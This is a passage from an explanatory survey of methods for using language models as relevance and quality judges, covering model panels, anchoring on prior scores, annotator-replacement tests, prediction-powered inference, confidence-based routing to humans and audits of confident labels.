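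Thomas and colleagues place their system between human verification and full automation, because people check some of the labels but not all. People still provide the trusted labels, choose the prompt, decide which aspects of relevance to ask about and investigate changes. They also have to keep writing harder tests, because the best labellers and prompts eventually all score near the maximum on the old ones.

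The weekly check mainly detects change. If the model has undervalued a certain kind of page from the start, the disagreement rate will stay steady and may never look suspicious. Only the searchers' labels could reveal the mistake, and only if they include enough pages of that kind. Searchers make mistakes too, for example when a distracting caption or an unreliable page sways them. Thomas and colleagues warn that website owners might start writing for the model that labels their pages.

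### Panels of several models

A team can also ask several models and combine their votes. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere (2024) tested a panel of three smaller models: GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's own Command R. In the main test, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question contained the known correct answer. The table shows the judges' agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

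| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single small model | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel of three small models agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, at a seventh to an eighth of the cost. It also reduced favouritism, because no single judge's preference decided the score. On one of the datasets, each small model's score was most inflated when it judged its own answers.

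But GPT-4 was a weak baseline here. The researchers suspected that it was using outside knowledge instead of comparing the two answers, and when they told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel was also only slightly better than its best member on two datasets and slightly worse on the third.

Kohli later tested nine larger models and found the same pattern. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On the two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. If the nine models had made their errors independently, the panel should have reached about 94% on the main dataset.

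Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and the measured φ of 0.39, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new ones make different mistakes. Human annotators aren't fully independent either, but the same calculation gives them between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

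Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on the same kinds of task and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60/40 split between two labels, about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

Better ways of combining the votes hardly help. In Kohli's tests, the Dawid–Skene method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. The one-coin method had worked well for He and colleagues after they removed the bad workers. But these methods infer skill from agreement, so models that make the same mistake can look skilled.

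Test questions are more useful because they can identify the best single judge. A panel mainly helps a team that doesn't know which judge to trust, and a team that builds one shouldn't simply choose the most accurate models. Li and colleagues took such panels and replaced one or two models ranked in the top six for accuracy with models ranked 15th or lower. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong models they removed had mostly repeated one another's votes.

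### Votes from copies of one model

The cheapest panel is one model that a team runs several times. Its answers can vary between runs, so voting removes some accidental mistakes, but it also makes a mistake more likely if the model makes it in most runs. If a model wrongly accepts a page in 10% of runs, the majority of five runs will be wrong only about 1% of the time. If a page repeats the query in its heading and this leads the model to accept it wrongly in 90% of runs, the majority of five will be wrong about 99% of the time.

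Removing the worst of five copies of a model with the same prompt doesn't help, because they all have the same weakness, whereas five crowd workers might include one who reads more than the heading.

Asking a model to act as five people does not replace five independent raters. In tests by Thomas and colleagues at Bing, simulating five raters lowered kappa by 0.13 on average. They point out that the model writes the five ratings one after another, with the earlier ones in its context, so the ratings are not really independent.

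### Judges that see an earlier score

In crowd work, a second worker often reviews the first worker's output. A team might do the same with models by passing the first model's score to the second, or by leaving an old score in the prompt when a model judges a revised text.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether showing a model an earlier score affects the score it gives. Eight models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading rules. In another, it also gave an attempt number, said that the text was a revision and listed a "prior score". The researchers picked that score at random from scores below 4 and used the same texts in both conditions, so the extra lines contained no information about quality.

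Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when given the extra lines. Average grades fell by 0.71 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.41 with GPT-4.1, but changed by only 0.03 with Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, its grade fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so this may not be anchoring in the strict sense, in which a judgment moves towards the number seen first. Being told that the text was a revision alone lowered the grade from 5.0 to 4.8, and the full set of extra lines lowered it to 4.4. On a summary, by contrast, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.27. Perhaps the model sometimes gives a lower grade because a first attempt failed, whatever score that attempt received.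 The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the other added lines.

The researchers also tested wrong labels on real data from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. An older model had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when the prompt left out the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

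Warning the model to ignore the earlier verdict prevented the drop in accuracy on these 219 messages but did not reduce the effect on the summary's grade. Asking the model to reason step by step made that effect larger. The safest solution is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt, just as a team that wants independent human labels has to hide the model's labels from the people doing the labeling.

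### Can the model replace an annotator?

Test questions show how accurate a model is, but not whether that is good enough. A kappa of 0.6 may be poor on a task where people nearly always agree and excellent on one where they rarely do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual annotators:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
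2. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining people.
3. Count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
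5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people label a page as relevant, relevant and not relevant, and the model labels it as relevant. If we set aside the third person, the model agrees with both remaining people and the third person agrees with neither, so the model does better. If we set aside the first person, the model and that person each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

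The outcome can depend on the allowance. Suppose that over 100 items, the model does better than a certain person on 15, the person does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The model does at least as well as the person on 80% of the items, and the person does at least as well as the model on 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins against this person even though it did slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't. Passing the test therefore means that the model is not worse than a typical annotator by more than the team has decided to accept.

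On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. This count is generous, because Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four methods. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to data in which different people labelled different items, as is common in crowd work. It compares agreement among groups of human labels with agreement after a model's label replaces one of them. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

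Both tests measure whether a model could take one person's place, but most teams want it to replace everyone. If one of three annotators consistently overrates long pages, the other two can outvote that person, but nobody can outvote a single model that labels everything. The tests also use the other annotators' labels as the standard, so the model would pass too easily if those annotators had seen its suggestions while labelling.

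### Correcting the model's average with a human sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that lets a team label everything with a model, then use a small sample of human labels to correct the average of the model's labels. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is.

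Suppose a team wants to know what share of a search engine's results are relevant. A model labels 10,000 random results, 70% of them as relevant. People and the model then both label another 400 random results. The people label 240 (60%) as relevant. The model labels 280 (70%) as relevant, because it wrongly accepts 60 (15% of the 400) and wrongly rejects 20 (5%).

The estimate is the model's average on the large set, plus the average difference between the human and model labels on the sample:

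0.70 + (20 − 60) / 400 = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

Here the people's labels alone would also have given 60%. The gain is in precision. The difference between the human and the model label is −1 on 15% of the sample, +1 on 5% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The variance of the human labels themselves is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and that of the model's labels is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard errors are therefore:

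with the model: √(0.21 / 10,000 + 0.19 / 400) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

human labels alone: √(0.24 / 400) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

People working without the model would need about 484 labels to reach the same precision, so the 10,000 model labels replace only about 84 human ones.

The model's labels help show when the sample is unrepresentative. If the model had called 72% of the sample relevant but only 70% of the large set, the sample would probably contain slightly too many relevant results, and the estimate would fall from 60% to 58%.

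A poor model can make the estimate worse. If this model were wrong on 25% of the results, equally often in each direction, the variance of the difference would be 0.25, more than the 0.24 for the human labels alone. GPT-3.5 disagreed with the assessors on 30% of the passages in the larger test of 2023, so the basic method would not have helped there. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the model's labels by how useful they are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased with any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 2.0 points, the same as about 590 human labels alone would give.

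Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. In that case, the 400 human labels in the example would be at most as useful as 800 without the correction.

### Why the sample needs labels from scratch

The correction measures the model's mistakes by comparing its labels with human ones, so it fails if people copy some of those mistakes. Suppose the people who label the 400 results can see the model's labels and copy half of its errors. They disagree with it on 30 wrongly accepted results and 10 wrongly rejected ones. The correction shrinks from 10 points to 5, and the estimate becomes 65%.

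The standard error also shrinks, from 2.2 to 1.6 points, because the human and model labels are now more similar. The team would report a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 68%, which does not include the right answer of 60%. If people accepted every model label, the estimate would be further off, at 70%, but its standard error would be even smaller, at 0.5 points.

Hiding the model's labels from crowd workers may not be enough to keep their checks independent. *Who determines what is relevant?* cites evidence that many crowd workers already use language models for their work. If they ask a similar model for the answers, the sample they label will contain many of the same mistakes as the model's labels. Bing's weekly check could have the same problem, since Thomas and colleagues don't say whether the assessors can see the labels they are checking.

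The sample also has to be random, or the team has to adjust for how it chose the items. A team that compares several search engines needs human labels on results from each, because the model may favour one. In the simulation by Clarke and Dietz, the model judge greatly overrated systems that used it in their ranking. Applying one average correction to all systems would leave the scores of these systems too high and the rest too low.

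Even a perfect correction fixes only the average. In the example, about 2,000 of the model's 10,000 labels are still wrong after the team corrects the total.

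## Sending only uncertain cases to people

To fix the individual mistakes in a model's labels, people have to look at the items the model got wrong, but nobody knows beforehand which ones those are. One way to guess is to use the model's own uncertainty. Routing by confidence keeps the model's label where the model is confident and sends the remaining items to a person. Jain and colleagues combined AI and human ratings this way for fact-checking. The method resembles having people review disagreements between two models, but it needs only one model.

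*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) fixes the quality of the accepted labels and lets the number of remaining items vary. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi and Sakai, with Ellen Voorhees and Ian Soboroff of NIST, 2024) fixes the number of human labels and builds the best collection it can from them.

### Confidence from simulated annotators

In Jung and colleagues' study, language models judge which of two texts, such as two chatbot answers, people would prefer. The obvious measure of a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its choice, was far too high. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked no better.

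Jung and colleagues instead had the model imitate several people:

1. Take five human annotators and five comparisons that each of them has made.
2. Show the model the first annotator's five decisions, ask it to predict that person's verdict on a new pair, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Do the same for the other four annotators.
4. Average the probabilities. The answer with the higher average becomes the label, and that average is the confidence.

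If the five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30, the label is A with a confidence of 0.70, their average, although three of the runs gave A a probability of at least 0.85.

This reduced GPT-4-turbo's average gap from 22 points to 9.5, and that of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 37 to 7.5. But when the researchers replaced the annotators' decisions with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's gap still fell to 11 points. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore came from showing examples and averaging several runs, rather than from simulating the annotators. On a set of summaries, the real decisions mattered more. The gap there was 4 points with real decisions, 8 with random ones, and 20 with the plain probability.

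### Working out a threshold

A confidence of 0.70 means little until someone checks how often people agree with labels at that level. Suppose a team wants at least 90% agreement and has a calibration set of 500 pages that people have labeled for relevance. It runs the model on all 500 and compares two confidence thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the model is confident enough to give | 240 | 330 |
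| Labels that agree with people | 225 (93.8%) | 300 (90.9%) |
| Disagreements | 15 | 30 |
| Disagreements expected if true agreement were 90% | 24 | 33 |
| Chance of seeing so few if true agreement were 90% | 3% | 33% |
| 95% lower bound on agreement | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Both thresholds reach 90% on the calibration set, but the looser one could easily have done so by luck. To rule this out, Jung and colleagues compute an exact upper bound on the rate of disagreement. With n accepted labels and k disagreements, it is the largest rate R for which

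P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ 0.05

With 15 disagreements among 240 labels, R is 9.5%, so agreement is at least 90.5% and the strict threshold just passes. With 30 disagreements among 330 labels, R is 12.1%, so the looser threshold fails. It had 300 agreements and needed 307. It did worse because people agreed with only 75 (83%) of the 90 extra labels it accepts.

Jung and colleagues test the strictest threshold first, then loosen it step by step and stop at the first failure. The order matters because a team that tried a hundred thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed would have a hundred chances to pass one by luck. The first threshold must accept at least 29 items, because 28 agreements out of 28 give a lower bound of only 89.9%.

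If the team applies the strict threshold to 10,000 new pages, the model will label about 4,800 and people will judge about 5,200. The 95% means that if many teams followed this procedure, each with its own calibration set, at most about one in twenty would end up with a threshold whose true agreement is below 90%.

### Coverage and agreement in the tests

Jung and colleagues used three judges in a row. They started with Mistral-7B, used GPT-3.5 for the pairs on which Mistral-7B was not confident, and used GPT-4-turbo for the pairs that remained. Each judge had its own confidence threshold. They required a 90% chance of meeting the target, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets.

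| Dataset | Target agreement | Share of pairs labelled | Divisions that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of online posts) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena (chatbot answers) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers, ties allowed) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The guarantee held, but the method left between 37% and 57% of the pairs unlabeled. In this study, "escalate" means sending a pair to a stronger model rather than to people, and pairs got no label when all three judges were unsure. A team that needs a label for every pair would have to send those to people.

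Simpler rules did not reliably meet the target. On ChatArena, accepting GPT-4-turbo's label whenever its confidence was at least 85% covered 95% of the pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of the divisions. Another rule used the lowest threshold that reached the target on the calibration set, without computing a bound. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, it succeeded 54% of the time on ChatArena and 48% on TL;DR. These rates are close to half because a sample overstates the true agreement roughly as often as it understates it.

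### Later tests of threshold guarantees

A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can be confident and wrong. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. Either run alone looks confident, but the average is 0.55, so the pair counts as uncertain. They tested this method with Qwen2.5 in three sizes and Llama 3.1 70B on chatbot answers. With the error limit set at 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted labels were wrong on average.

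Badshah and colleagues' rule for choosing a threshold is more permissive than Jung and colleagues'. The number of disagreements in the calibration set has to be at least one below 10% of the accepted labels. In the worked example, the looser threshold passes because it has 30 disagreements among 330 accepted labels and the rule allows 32. This rule keeps the error rate within the limit on average across calibration sets, so a particular team can exceed it, whereas Jung and colleagues' rule limits the chance that a team does. Badshah and colleagues' average error rates were so close to 10% that many of their individual test runs probably exceeded the limit.

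Both methods assume that agreement rises with confidence. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption breaks down when the judge must pick the best of many answers. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement. On TL;DR with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this happened in 11% of comparisons with 5 candidate summaries and 30% with 20. If confidence were unrelated to agreement, the figure would be about 50%.

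In their solution, the judge first produces a shortlist that is very likely to contain the answer people prefer, then picks one answer from it or abstains. In both steps, the stricter threshold had lower agreement than the looser one in at most 8% of comparisons. The success rates of the two steps multiply, so if the shortlist contains the preferred answer 95% of the time and the choice from it is right 95% of the time, the overall guarantee is about 90%.

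These later studies used open models, some of them from 2024, and no leading commercial model. A stronger judge would probably label more items at the same target. The guarantee doesn't depend on the judge's skill, because a poor judge has to abstain more often.

### Spending a fixed number of human labels

TREC's organisers usually know how many assessor hours they can pay for, so a fixed budget is more realistic than a fixed error rate. Takehi and Sakai's method, LARA, starts with a model's probability for each relevance grade. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, so a document with 55% for "relevant" and 45% for "not relevant" has a margin of 10 points. A person's label is most useful where the margin is smallest.

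Sending people just the uncertain cases works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and they often aren't. Suppose a model overestimates relevance, assigning 50% to documents that are relevant one time in ten and 85% to documents that are relevant half the time. People would review the first group, which is mostly irrelevant, while the second group would enter the collection as relevant without review, though half of it is irrelevant.

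LARA corrects the probabilities as it goes along:

1. A person judges the document with the smallest margin.
2. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) uses all human labels so far to learn how the model's probabilities relate to actual relevance.
3. LARA recomputes the margins from the corrected probabilities and picks the next document.
4. When the budget runs out, every remaining document gets the label that the corrected probabilities favour.

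In the example, LARA would learn that documents at 85% are actually about as likely to be relevant as not, send those to people, and mark the documents at 70% as not relevant without a person seeing them.

Takehi and Sakai tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on four existing TREC collections. The table shows Kendall's tau between each method's ranking of 131 systems and the official ranking for TREC-8. "Uncorrected" means people judged the documents with the smallest margins according to the model's own probabilities.

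| Human labels (share of all) | People only, pooling | Model and people, uncorrected | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (0.2%) | 0.547 | 0.789 | 0.845 |
| 1,360 (1.6%) | 0.699 | 0.794 | 0.882 |
| 5,400 (6%) | 0.882 | 0.818 | 0.904 |
| 21,700 (25%) | 0.940 | 0.883 | 0.950 |
| 43,400 (50%) | 0.982 | 0.912 | 0.977 |

Without any human labels, the model had a tau of 0.788. Having people judge 170 uncertain documents barely changed tau, but using the same number of labels to correct the model's probabilities raised it to 0.845. When only a few labels are available, they help far more if they are used to correct the model's bias than if they only correct single documents. When people judged half of all documents, ordinary pooling did slightly better than LARA.

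LARA also reduced large errors in the ranking of individual systems. With the model's labels alone, one system was 99 places out of position. With LARA and 5,400 human labels, the largest error was 20 places, about the same as for pooling with that many human labels.

How much LARA helps depends on the model and the prompt. On two of the other collections, Llama 3.1 70B reached a tau of about 0.95 by itself, so human labels could improve it little. On TREC-8, a prompt based on Bing's raised the model's own tau from 0.788 to 0.871, about as much as 680 human labels did with the basic prompt. But the same prompt made the rankings slightly worse on TREC-7, and a team without human labels could not have known in advance whether it would help. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, LARA needed a quarter of all the human labels on TREC-7 to match what the larger model achieved without any.

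For the documents that LARA selected for human labeling, the researchers reused labels that TREC had collected years earlier instead of asking new assessors, and they treated those labels as correct. The official ranking uses the same labels, so LARA's ranking was bound to approach it as the budget grew. A new assessor would have disagreed with some of the old labels, probably most often on the uncertain documents that LARA selects. The TREC-7 and TREC-8 labels have also been public for decades, so Llama may have been trained on some of them.

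### What the guarantee leaves out

LARA gives no guarantee, and it is easy to read too much into the one that comes with a threshold. In the worked example, that guarantee allows up to 480 wrong labels among the 4,800 the model gives, all on pages that no person will see. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. General overconfidence does little harm here, because calibration then sets a higher threshold. The errors that get past the threshold are those the judge makes with as much confidence as it has in its best labels. Simulated annotators can't reliably reveal these errors, because all five are the same model.

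The 90% is also an average, so it can hide low agreement on some kinds of query. Suppose a tenth of the 4,800 accepted labels are for medical queries, where people agree with the model only 65% of the time, and agreement on the rest is 97%. Overall agreement is still 93.8%, so the threshold passes, but more than half of the wrong labels are medical. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven, and offers a version of its method that estimates error rates separately for different kinds of output. This takes more human labels, because the 240 accepted calibration pages would include only about 24 medical ones, and even perfect agreement on those would give a lower bound of 88%.

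New items also have to resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a case where they differed by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The 85% target was still met in 91% of the divisions, though the judges labelled 55% of the pairs instead of 63%. This is encouraging for teams that evaluate new systems, but the questions in both sets came from the same source. A threshold calibrated on English web pages may not work for court judgments or for pages written to fool the judge.

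*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers partial help. It uses human labels to estimate how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, and then corrects the judge's average. The corrected average remains unbiased under a shift between the calibration and test data, though presumably only if the judge's error rates stay the same. A team still can't use an accurate average to decide which individual labels to trust.

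Finally, the guarantee covers agreement with people, who can be wrong. Jung and colleagues give an example in which two answers to the question "Who is Nicola Tesla?" are compared. The first is "A great electrical engineer". The second is much longer and refers to Tesla, a man, as "she" throughout. All the annotators preferred the second answer. Mistral-7B chose it too, with enough confidence for its label to stand, so the method counts this as a success.

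Closer agreement is therefore not always better. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that a few of the 54 judges it tested agreed with the human consensus more than people usually agree with each other, which could mean that they were more reliable or that they oversimplified. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead aims for correct verdicts on questions with factual answers. When the judge is unsure, it looks for evidence and tries again. If it is still unsure, it flags the answer for human review. This might have caught the mistake about Tesla if the judge had been unsure at first.

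### Auditing labels that the model was sure about

People who review only uncertain items will never find the model's confident errors. They can find such errors by also checking a random sample of the accepted labels. Suppose the model confidently marks advertisements that repeat the query as relevant, and these advertisements account for 3% of the 4,800 accepted labels, or 144. If people judge 200 accepted pages chosen at random, they can expect to find about six of these advertisements, and the chance of finding none is only 0.2%.

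The audit adds less than 4% to the 5,200 pages that people already have to judge. The auditors should not see the model's labels. Correcting six labels hardly improves the collection, but the team can use the errors to search for similar pages. It can then either change the prompt or send all such pages to people, and calibrate again.

An audit can still miss rare errors. If the model makes a certain mistake on only 5 of the 4,800 pages, an audit of 200 pages has about a one-in-five chance of including any of them. A team that is particularly worried about medical queries should draw a separate random sample from those.

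*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, used a model to judge whether an agent had held back. To check the model, three people independently labelled 200 of the same responses. The model differed from the human majority on only 4, each time recording that the agent had held back when people thought it had not. If that pattern were real, the agents' scores would be slightly too high. But in a second round with 80 responses, the model made one error in each direction. The two rounds show that the model is accurate on such material, but six errors are too few to show whether it is biased.

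### When people judge only the hard cases

Routing can leave people with cases on which they agree less. Jung and colleagues had three to five crowd workers judge each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90.2% of the workers chose the majority answer on pairs that the model judges had labelled, compared with 81.5% on pairs the judges had left unlabelled. The 81.5% reflects less agreement than it seems to, because three people choosing at random would average 75%, and five would average 69%.

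The difference suggests that the judges were unsure about the right pairs, but it also means that human labels are less dependable on those pairs. Suppose one person judges each of the 5,200 uncertain pages in the worked example and matches the majority 81.5% of the time, while the model's 4,800 labels match it 93.8% of the time. Agreement over all 10,000 pages is then about 87%, below the target of 90%. Having three people vote on each uncertain page would help, but it would take 15,600 human labels, more than the 10,000 needed for one person to judge every page.

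Sending people only the uncertain cases probably cuts their working time by a smaller share than it cuts the number of pages they judge, because the model judges the pages that people could have judged quickly. Neither Jung and colleagues nor Takehi and Sakai measured how long people took, whether they tired sooner, or whether their standards shifted after hundreds of borderline cases. An assessor who no longer sees clearly relevant pages might start giving the top grade to the best of the doubtful ones.

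Mixing the unmarked audit sample into the assessors' normal work would give them some easy pages for comparison. A team could test whether hard cases change people's judgment by giving the same easy pages to other assessors who see a normal mixture, then comparing the labels.
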